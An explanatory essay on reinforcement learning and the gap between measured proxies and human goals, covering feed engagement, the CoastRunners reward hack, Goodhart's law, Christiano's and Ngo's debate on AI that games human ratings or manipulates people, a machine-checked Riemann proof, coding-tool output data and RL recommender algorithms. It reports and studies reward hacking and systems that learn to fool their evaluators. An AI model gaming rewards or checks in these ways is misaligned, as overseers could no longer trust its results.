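# Better reinforcement learning and the gap between measured objectives and what people want

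## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Engineers have used RL to build Go players, robot controllers, chat assistants and parts of the software that decides what people see online. Somebody has to choose what the score measures, and it has to be something a machine can record or compute, such as clicks, minutes spent, sales or thumbs-up ratings. These measures are seldom exactly what anyone wants. A recurring worry is that as RL improves, systems will get much better at raising such scores, while people will get better only slowly at stating what they want or teaching it to a machine.

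Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, illustrated this worry with Facebook's news feed in a talk in June 2019. He argued that because the feed can optimise only for things like time spent on the page, it cannot show people what is most valuable to them: "It can only get you to keep scrolling." That wording comes from his written notes, Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, which he said he endorsed more than his words on the day. On stage he was milder, calling the situation at Facebook "somewhat bad" and emphasising the long run, when the gap between such measures and the things people care about "could be quite large".

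The written sentence is too strong if taken literally. People sometimes spend time on an item because it is valuable, so a feed trained to maximise viewing time will show some valuable items. But its training doesn't favour them over worthless items that are equally absorbing.

The example rests on a distinction between two kinds of task. In a closed task, anyone can easily check success. Ought lists winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue and persuading a man called Bob to buy a book. In an open-ended task, such as designing a great board game, raising the value a company creates for society or finding a book that will help Bob, working out what success means is a large part of the job. Each closed task is close enough to an open-ended one that people are tempted to substitute it. A bookseller who wants to help Bob but can measure only sales, for example, will probably end up judging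 success by sales.

Vagueness is only part of the difficulty. The results of a decision may also take years to appear, and someone who consults an expert about, say, laser eye surgery usually knows too little to check the expert's reasoning. Ought proposed factored evaluation, which breaks the task of judging a hard answer into smaller questions whose answers are easy enough to judge directly.

### How a feed learns

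Suppose Bob opens a news feed. The *state* is what the software has on record about him at that moment, such as the hour, what he opened earlier, and how long he stayed. An *action* is showing him a particular item. The *reward* is the number of seconds he spends on it, and the *reward function* is the formula that calculates this number from his behaviour. The *policy* is the rule that picks an item for each state. During training, the system tries items, records how long he spends on each, and changes the policy to favour the choices that held him longer.

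Most RL systems count more than the next reward. They try to raise the *return*, for which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward. At γ = 0 the system is *myopic* and counts only r₀. At γ = 0.9 its planning horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still matter much to the sum, is roughly ten steps.

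Some invented figures show how this affects Bob. The feed has two candidates for him. A guide to mending a dripping tap will hold his attention for 40 seconds, after which he will put the phone down and mend the tap. A celebrity quarrel will hold it for 30 seconds and lead to two sequels of 30 seconds each. A myopic system shows the guide, because 40 is more than 30. With γ = 0.9, the quarrel is worth 30 + 27 + 24.3 = 81.3 and the guide is still worth 40, so the system shows the quarrel. A long horizon is not bad in itself, because if the reward were Bob's own considered judgement of each item, the same formula would favour the guide, as long as he values a mended tap more than the quarrel and its sequels.

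The mathematics of RL doesn't require the reward to be measured in seconds. Murphy reports a conjecture, the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as a reward summed over time. Whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. If it is true, what is good for Bob would fit the formula as well as his seconds do, but the server only has data on the seconds.

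Neural networks made the technique usable on problems of this size. Early RL systems stored the policy as a table with a row for every state, which is impractical when there are many states. If the state is just the last ten items Bob viewed from a stock of a thousand, the table needs 10³⁰ rows. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) credits networks with two improvements. They can encode policies over far more states than a table can hold, and they can learn from raw data the useful features that human experts previously had to prepare. DeepMind's DQN reached human level on some Atari games using only the screen image and the score. AlphaGo played board positions it had never seen in training at least as well as any human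 expert. The equivalent for a feed is choosing well for a user even when no earlier user had exactly the same history.

### A boat that scored well and lost the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race fast and preferably ahead of the other boats. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

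The learning algorithm worked, but the score was a faulty *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the goal people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of failure *reward hacking*, meaning that the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. Circling the lagoon scored well because the learner was skilled enough to time its laps. A less skilled learner might well have scored more by following the course.

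The boat example is limited as evidence. OpenAI noted that imperfect, easily measured proxies often work well, and anyone watching this one could see that the boat was burning and going in circles instead of finishing the race. Bob's feed has no finish line to make a failure that obvious, and the server's data look much the same whether he is scrolling with pleasure or because he cannot stop.

### The premises

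Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Signals that a machine can record quickly are easier to optimise than what people want.
2. Progress in RL strengthens the optimisation of whatever signal its users choose.
3. Methods for stating or learning what people want improve more slowly.
4. Those who deploy the systems train them on the recorded signal anyway.

The conclusion is that the measured signal diverges from the *true goal*, meaning what the people affected would want on reflection, whether or not anyone can measure it. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" draws a similar conclusion about whole societies.

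Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the advantage of recorded signals as "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Properties that help include fast checking, the ability to check many attempts at once, and a graded score rather than only a pass or fail. Time spent on a page has all of these properties, while whether an item did Bob any good has none of them, and people may not even agree on the answer.

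How easy a signal is to check does not determine whether it is a good proxy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematics problems with a definite answer. It rates the gap as larger for answering questions by search, even though both checks are automatic, because a score for overlap with a reference answer can reward the wrong passage. Problems arise when a check rewards something other than the goal and the optimiser is strong enough to find those cases.

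Amodei and colleagues listed the increasing promise of RL first among the trends that make such failures more pressing, and wrote that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. But a better algorithm is better at raising whatever reward it is given, and it would raise Bob's considered verdict too if someone could supply that as a number.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that understanding lags, and the 2019 version of that claim is now dated. Ought wrote that "we only really know how to apply ML" (machine learning) where there are clean metrics or rapid feedback. Since then, developers have routinely used *reward models*, which learn from human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer and then supply the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two copies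 of a small language model, one trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker and the other on open-ended chat requests with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversation, the model's win rate was 4.3% before training, 29.9% after training with the checker and 61.2% after training with the reward model. On a standard mathematics test, the two copies scored almost the same, at 79.8% and 79.2%.

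RL can evidently improve open-ended work, so the claim that it needs clean metrics no longer holds. But another language model judged those conversations, and the reward model was a prediction of human ratings, so the experiment shows only that training on one proxy for quality raised the score on another. The claim that open-ended work lags can still hold if it means that RL improves such work more slowly than work with clean metrics. The lag also takes a particular form on platforms, which try to infer what users want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this inference rests on a mistaken assumption.

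Deployers can do damage by optimising a measured signal even if understanding of what people want does not lag. A company might know that Bob would rather mend his tap and still train on seconds, because seconds sell advertising. Whittlestone and colleagues expect long-term financial return to drive most commercial uses of AI, and doubt that one reward function can always maximise that return without harming users' welfare. Conversely, the argument would fail if deployers declined to optimise signals they distrust, even if understanding stood still.

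Whittlestone and colleagues also suggested watching for uneven progress across the technical areas of deep RL. If methods that widen its use, such as learning from less data or training in better simulations, advance while problems of safety, alignment and security stay open, that may be a warning that people will deploy systems before solving those problems. They did not expect substantial progress on safe exploration or value alignment in the near future.

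Their proposal is narrower than the argument above because it compares branches of one research field and barely addresses how well anyone understands Bob. It also describes a sign to look for but doesn't measure either speed. They noted that progress on alignment would ease the worry about badly chosen rewards, but would also quickly make deep RL suitable for more uses.

### Falling behind and getting worse

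"The signal pulls away from the goal" can mean two quite different things for Bob. In a *relative gap*, the proxy and the true goal both improve, but the proxy improves more. In an *absolute loss*, the true goal gets worse while the proxy improves. Invented figures again:

| | Bob's minutes on the feed per evening | Bob's considered verdict on the evening, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 20 | 5 |
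| After, with a relative gap | 40 | 6 |
| After, with an absolute loss | 40 | 3 |

A company that records only minutes would count the last two rows as equally successful. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that engagement on real platforms (recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time) can rise because people find more that they enjoy, or because the platform shows them more provocative and divisive material.

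Undoing the training would help Bob if it caused an absolute loss, but would leave him worse off if it caused only a relative gap. With a relative gap, he could still complain about missed gains, since the same effort aimed at his real interests might have brought him to 9.

The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence of a loss must show whether the true goal rose or fell and state the point of comparison, because a feed can be worse than last year's and still better than no feed. To show a relative gap, we need to put minutes and verdicts on a common scale, for instance by measuring each as a share of its best attainable value, which is harder than it seems.

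The four premises support at most the relative gap. Showing an absolute loss requires the further premise that, beyond some point, raising the signal means achieving less of the true goal. That is plausible where the signal and the goal compete for a fixed resource such as Bob's evening, but it does not follow from the proxy being imperfect.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, makes a similar distinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and model optimisation as keeping only the outcomes where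 M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. In the benign case, the average of G among the remaining outcomes keeps rising to its maximum, even though M becomes less and less informative about G. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, and G has twice the variance of ξ, each extra unit of M comes with about two-thirds of a unit of G on average, so the gap is purely relative. In their strong case, the average of G falls to its minimum, which is more extreme than an absolute loss requires.

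El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that whether the discrepancy is harmful depends on how it is distributed, and above all on how often it is enormous. In Bob's case, this is how often he could come across items that would hold his attention for hours without benefiting him.

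## Why goals that can be measured quickly are easier to optimise

In 2019 Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people want, gave a reason why something like Wei's verifier's law should hold, and drew a gloomy conclusion from it. Part I of *What failure looks like* is titled "You get what you measure", and its example involves a voter who is also called Bob.

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or they can build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for actions that lead to a vote for Alice. Both methods are powerful for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. But Christiano argues that trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. Anyone helping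 him decide has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still helps, but they need that understanding to know what to conclude from it.

Delay is part of the difficulty. A campaign that telephones voters knows by evening which script won the most promises, so it can run hundreds of trials in a year, while the effects of an election may take four years to appear. Even then, Bob can't see the country as it would have been under the other candidate, and no instrument measures how close the actual country comes to what he wants. Old records and simulations can shorten the delay, but they don't provide the missing measurement.

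Christiano's other examples mix the two difficulties. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. Crime is the easier case, because a survey of victims can reveal offences that nobody reported to the police. It is much less clear what survey would reveal that someone was mistaken in reporting a good life.

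People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen this difference because it can try a huge number of strategies. As an invented example, suppose that campaign scripts vary in how many votes they win and how well they inform voters, and that these qualities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. The campaign can measure only votes, so it keeps the script that wins the most. If it tries ten scripts, the winner will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical script at winning votes and 0.5 better at informing people. If it tries a million, the figures are 4.9 and 1.5. The extra search improves both qualities, but the difference between them grows from about 1 to 3.4, which is a relative gap in the sense used earlier.

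### Patching the proxies

Christiano expects something worse than a relative gap. He argues that people will try to harness this kind of optimisation by building proxies for what they care about, and that over time the proxies will diverge from what they care about. His first example is business: "Corporations will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit." Eventually, he writes, this will mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". He also expects that when investors try to do some good with their profits, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded, and that police forces will drive down complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures.

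For a while, people will cope by improving the proxy and banning the worst abuses when they recognise a problem, much as regulators do now. But as the system grows more complex, nobody will be able to tell by reasoning alone which repair will help, so people will have to use trial and error. That requires a quick measure of whether a repair is working, such as the number of complaints, which is itself another proxy. Eventually, large attempts at reform will meet resistance from millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals, and a country that slows down will fall behind the others. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people will in fact be getting richer for a while.

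Christiano's argument depends mostly on the step about patching. If people can keep repairing proxies faster than the proxies fail, he has described ordinary regulation, with its usual delays and scandals. The essay gives a reason to expect the repairs to get harder, but it doesn't estimate how quickly or give an example of this happening.

It is also unclear whether he is predicting an absolute loss. Theft and extortion suggest that he is, but he later accepted that people might benefit enormously from AI while this was going on, and said that his concern was their share of influence over the future. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. Such a person may live in great comfort but has lost control, and whether he is worse off depends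 on how much he wanted to do with that control.

### Dantzig's vinegar

An early critic of the essay answered it with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer came up with. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and settled for a common-sense diet. The critic concluded that people try a new method on everything but soon notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there, and that computers had not made anyone forget about love or justice just because they couldn't calculate them.

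Others replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore. An RL system has to act on the world to be useful, and its mistakes are likely to be less obvious than recommending huge amounts of vinegar. One of them added that Christiano's scenario concerns a time when AI runs nearly all of the economy, which has no real precedent.

The story is also weaker evidence for patching than the critic intended. Dantzig patched his proxy several times and never got an edible menu. He came to no harm because he could judge a menu at a glance and had a good diet to go back to. Few people can judge a pension fund, or ten years of reading a news feed, that quickly.

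The critic also asked why there was no sign of the slow catastrophe when machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s. The answer at the time was that AI had barely touched the economy, and that disputes over biased algorithms were an early sign, because nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. This answer is weak because the disputes show that designers may neglect goals they cannot measure, but not that the neglect gets worse as the algorithms get better.

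The critic's best question was why anyone should single out measurability when deep learning had other weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data. A country's GDP is easy to measure but has only a few hundred data points, far too few for deep learning, so one could tell an equally worrying story about AI that understands shops but not economies. A defender of the essay replied that further progress would probably remove the other weaknesses, and that the problem most likely to remain unsolved was getting systems to do what people mean rather than what they measure. That is a guess about the future of the field, and Christiano's claim is still hard to test in practice because the areas where AI advances fastest often have both quick checks and plenty of data.

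### From short tasks to long ones

Another researcher, Richard Ngo, disputed the idea that AI would be limited to measurable goals. He argued that a system would need a broad understanding of the world to get away with extortion or to hide the true level of crime from determined investigators. Developers could hardly teach it that by rewarding each crime that had not led to an arrest some months later. They would more likely train it on short tasks with quick feedback and rely on it to apply the same good reasoning to long ones. Ngo argued that a system that could do this should also be able to apply its understanding of vague instructions to new tasks, as people do when they start a new job.

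Christiano agreed that skills might carry over from short tasks to long ones, but denied that they would carry over from goals that can be measured to goals that can't. Developers who reward a system for following instructions may get one that follows instructions, or one that does whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Both will earn good ratings after a week, and both may earn them after a year, so developers can't tell from testing which one they have. Ngo's argument therefore addresses goals that take a long time to measure, but not goals that can't be measured at all. Ngo replied that a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training, so it would more naturally learn to do as it is told. Neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question.

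Ngo's second argument was about checks made after training. Developers need so much feedback for training that each piece must take little effort to produce, but society can evaluate a system far more thoroughly once it is in use. A police force might train its software on daily complaint figures while criminologists spend years studying how much crime there really is. Software that never trained on the criminologists' findings would not have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to erode this protection, since they will naturally look for training methods that do well on whatever check decides whether a system stays in use. He thought they could quite realistically collect ten thousand historical examples of year-long plans to train on.

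They also disagreed about competition. Ngo argued that firms chasing crude metrics lose, since a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and a company obsessed with keeping customers this month will lose them over the year. Christiano replied that making money, gaining users and surviving long term are also easily measured goals. That seems right, so competition will correct a firm's bad choice of proxy for profit, but it won't correct the ways profit is a poor measure of customers' welfare unless they eventually cost the firm money.

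When Ngo criticised Part I, he took it to be about narrow tools that firms adopt under competitive pressure. Christiano replied that the systems might understand the world in detail, and that his argument did not need competition to intensify. It needed only that measurable goals are easier to pursue, so that those who pursue them succeed more often and come to control more resources. Ngo then said that he no longer fully endorsed his critique and had much more sympathy with the argument, though he still doubted that systems would generalise in the bad way.

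Christiano was more optimistic than he sounded in his essay. He told Ngo that techniques for getting AI to pursue hard-to-measure goals would most likely succeed, and that he had been describing what would happen if they failed. He told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the cases where all goes well.

Christiano also did not accept the news feed of the day as an example of what Part I describes. Ngo had suggested that Facebook's feed steers the world, in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano answered that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. If the feed polarises people, he argued, that is because certain short-term events happen to have that effect, and improving the feed would not direct it more strongly towards polarisation. He thought that large-scale experiments on users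 came closer to real steering, at least if companies extended them to more people and longer periods and kept whatever worked. Citing Part I as an account of what Facebook was already doing therefore goes beyond what Christiano claimed.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics now offers a better test than anything available in 2019. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters had recently expected a proof in about 2035, and as late as July had expected one in the 2040s.

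The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their account shows how much work it takes to make a check trustworthy. A system that searches for anything a checker will accept might find a bug in the checker or prove a slightly different theorem, the mathematical equivalent of circling the lagoon for points. To rule out the wrong theorem, the communities took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in number theory had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical. To rule out a bug, they ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check, in which an independently written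 program went through the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on and found no errors.

The result that passed the check was the one mathematicians had wanted for more than 150 years. A measurable goal can also be worth achieving. Where experts have stated the goal exactly and the check is sound, stronger optimisation produces more of what people asked for, and Christiano's worry doesn't apply.

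The gap does arise when mathematicians also want to understand a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

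In August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao asked about a long proof that a computer has verified but nobody understands, including the people who prompted the tool. He described explanation as a "fuzzier" target than verification and said current AI tools have a decidedly mixed record at it, though he expects them to improve considerably. He also warns that a proof can be too slickly written, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Training on readers' first impressions might produce proofs like this.

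This comparison partly answers the objection about data. Proving and explaining draw on the same mathematical literature, and often the same models do both, so a shortage of data is a less likely reason for the difference. It is still a rough test, because explanations have to come after proofs, 17 million lines would be hard for anyone to explain, and the guide was only days old. Human judgement also guided the search for the proof. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had no checker to show whether that approach was promising when he chose it.

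### Code written and software shipped

Programming shows a similar pattern, with better data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared their later output. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

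| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, new apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

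The authors' explanation is that people have become the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code and decide to launch the product, and a flood of code is little use without more of that work. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how well one can stand in for the other, at 0.25, a low figure. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, this gives:

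output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is what the AI supplies and H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an infinite A would raise output by only 26%, so any much larger increase has to come from more human effort.

This is a clear case of a relative gap. The tools increased lines of code and commits, which can be counted immediately, far more than they increased the amount of software that people use, which is closer to the actual goal. The figures show no sign of an absolute loss, since releases went up and use of new apps held steady.

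The findings of Demirer and colleagues don't show that RL caused the gap, however, because the study compared developers with and without the tools, not tools trained with RL against tools trained in other ways. Autocomplete dates from 2022, before RL became a standard way of training models to code, and it produced the same pattern of shrinking gains, with lines of code rising by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Ease of measurement may not be the cause either. Releases are as easy to count as commits, and the main difference is that they come later, after more human work. If future agents also take over reviewing and launching, releases could catch up with commits even if nobody has found a better way to measure software quality.

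## How reinforcement learning is used to choose what people see

So far Bob's feed has been a single program that picks one item at a time. Real feeds pass each request through several programs in turn, and RL often controls only one of them.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube filled its homepage from roughly 100 million videos. A *candidate generator* retrieved a few hundred videos that suited the user's history and situation. A *ranker*, a neural network, then scored each one on predicted clicks, expected engagement and several other factors. The music app that *Gryphon* (2026) describes had more stages. More than 15 generators put forward 10,000 candidates for each request, a quick filter cut these to 3,000, and a final ranker ordered them.

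However many stages there are, the app shows Bob the top of the list, logs what he clicks, watches and skips, and adds the log to the next version's training data. What the app shows him therefore affects what the next version learns, with or without RL.

### The weighted score

Most rankers rely on supervised learning, in which a model studies past records to predict an outcome, such as whether Bob will click. A formula then combines the predictions into one score. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, give the form of the score that Facebook used to decide which notifications to send:

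score = w₁ × P(event₁) + w₂ × P(event₂) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an event, such as a click or a comment, and each w is the weight that the company puts on it. In this invented example a click always has a weight of 1, and only the weight on comments changes:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 1 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
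| Guide to mending a tap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The higher weight moves the quarrel above the guide without any retraining or change in the predictions. A company can change what millions of people see by editing one number, and it can optimize a feed only for engagement without using RL.

Choosing the weights is difficult. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, mentions hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform. Kuaishou's engineers found that hand-tuned weights were inaccurate and didn't account for differences between users.

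### What RL changes

An ordinary ranker is myopic. It is trained only to predict accurately how Bob will respond to the items in front of him. RL instead trains the policy to increase the return, which can include rewards from later in the session or from later visits. The state and reward are much the same as in Bob's single-program feed, but the action is now a *slate*, the set of items he sees together.

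Ten videos out of a thousand candidates can form about 2.6 × 10²³ different slates, too many for a system to learn the value of each one separately. Recommender systems are also harder to train through practice than a Go program, which can play against itself millions of times. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reports that YouTube could not simulate viewers realistically enough to train on, so its system had to learn mostly from logs of what earlier systems had shown.

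### Learning from another system's choices

Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly. For each logged recommendation, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks video a for a user in state s, and R is the total reward that followed. ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make that pick more likely. The more reward followed a video, the more the method increases the policy's probability of picking it.

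Plain REINFORCE favors videos that the old system showed often, because a video could earn rewards only when it was shown. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with ten simulated videos worth 1 to 10 points. The old system showed the worst video 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. Plain REINFORCE learns to pick each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It picks the two middling videos, worth 5 and 6 points, about 14% of the time each, and the best less than 5% of the time.

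Their correction multiplies each update by π(a|s)/β(a|s), where π is the probability that the new policy would pick that video and β is the probability that the old system would. If the new policy is three times as likely to pick a video, each time the old system showed it counts three times. With this correction, the simulated learner settles on the best video. YouTube's logs came from many programs, some outside the team's control, so the researchers trained another network to estimate β.

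The ratio can become very large when β is tiny, and a few lucky videos can then dominate training, so the team capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They also corrected only for the current choice, ignoring how the new policy would change the situations users reached later. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying the ratios over several steps of a session.

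A second correction accounts for YouTube suggesting a slate of several videos at once. A policy that puts all its probability on the best video wastes the other places. Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the policy's probability of picking the video and K is the number of draws used to fill the slate. At K = 16, a video that the policy almost never picks gets an update nearly 16 times as large. Once its probability reaches 0.2, it already has a 97% chance of appearing somewhere in the slate, and the multiplier has dropped to about 0.6. At 0.5 the multiplier is practically zero, which leaves room for other good videos.

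In the live system, a video that the user did not click earned zero. Other rewards reflected "different user activities", in a formula that the team did not spell out, and the return added them up over 4 to 10 hours. The researchers tested each improvement on real users:

| Change to the system | Viewing time | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding some random exploration to the training data | +0.07% | not given |
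| Correcting for the old system's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for the slate | +0.85% | −0.16% |

They took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". The next change reduced the number of videos viewed but increased viewing time, and they cited the increase as the improvement. Either interpretation could be right, but neither number measures enjoyment.

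The experiments also don't show what YouTube gained from using RL, because each one compared one version of REINFORCE with another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The policy was also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker selected which of its suggestions people saw.

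### Putting a value on the future

Another family of methods learns values. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and then chooses actions with high estimates. Ie and colleagues made this practical for slates with a method called SlateQ. It assumes that Bob picks at most one item from a slate and that the items he ignores have no effect on him. The value of a slate is then an average over what he might pick:

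Q(s, slate) = sum over items i of P(Bob picks i from the slate) × Q(s, i)

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the tap guide was worth 40 seconds, and the quarrel with its sequels was worth 81.3. If Bob has a 60% chance of picking the guide and a 30% chance of picking the quarrel, a slate of the two is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 81.3 = 48.4 seconds. The system needs to learn values only for single items, because it can calculate the value of a slate this way.

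In a simulation where the reward was engagement over a whole session, a myopic recommender achieved 4.5% more engagement than random choice, and the best version of SlateQ, which plans ahead, achieved 9.7% more. SlateQ also recommended higher-quality documents. But the researchers had given each simulated user a limited time budget and made better documents use up less of it, so planning ahead favoured quality because quality kept users reading. On a real platform, other features, such as cliffhangers, might keep people reading just as well.

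They then tested SlateQ on the YouTube homepage for three weeks. In the ranker's score, they replaced predicted immediate engagement with predicted engagement over a period of days, giving less weight to later visits. They kept the score's other predictions and used the same network design and inputs as the existing ranker, which makes this a much cleaner test of a long planning horizon than the REINFORCE experiments. People who got the new version had significantly more engagement time per session. The researchers plotted this gain day by day but didn't state an overall figure.

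Facebook used value learning for a simpler choice, whether to send a notification or drop it. Gauci and colleagues rewarded the system for users' interactions and activity on Facebook and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. The system sends a notification if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by a large enough margin. If Bob is about to open the app anyway, a supervised model may still send him a notification because it predicts that he will click on it. For the RL system, Q(send) and Q(drop) differ little because he will open the app either way, so it can drop the notification.

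In a live test, this policy at first performed about as well as the supervised system, then overtook it while retraining each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but give no percentage. An automatic control kept the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the improvement probably didn't come from sending more. Their case studies cover notifications and video streaming, but not the news feed that Stuhlmüller criticised the following year.

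### Rewarding people for coming back

Engineers can also put return visits into the reward. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, did this for the product feed of an online shop:

reward = 1 × clicks + 0.005 × items scrolled past + 0.005 × β/(time until the next visit)

In this formula, β is a constant that sets the scale. The system gets five times as much from the last term when a customer comes back after one day as when a customer comes back after five.

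Zou and colleagues tested this system on artificial users and then on 17 days of logs, without showing its recommendations to any customers. They reweighted the logged visits to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. They estimated 4.0 clicks per visit and a gap of 3.9 days between visits, compared with 2.6 clicks and 5.7 days for the best rival method. These figures should be treated with caution because the same procedure gave one rival an average gap of 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the logs was 17 days.

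A version trained only on return time reached an estimated 3.7 clicks per visit, while a version trained only on clicks reached 2.6. If this holds for real customers, training on a longer-term measure can increase even short-term clicks. This wouldn't show that customers are more satisfied. Zou and colleagues treat frequent visits as a sign of satisfaction, but people may also return often out of habit or because they didn't find what they needed last time.

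Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, tried to avoid writing a reward formula at all. Their method shows a teacher two stretches of user history and asks which is better. A reward model then learns to give each recommendation a number so that the totals match the teacher's choices:

P(teacher prefers stretch 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards for the two stretches. If the totals are 2 and 3, the model gives the second stretch a 73% chance of winning.

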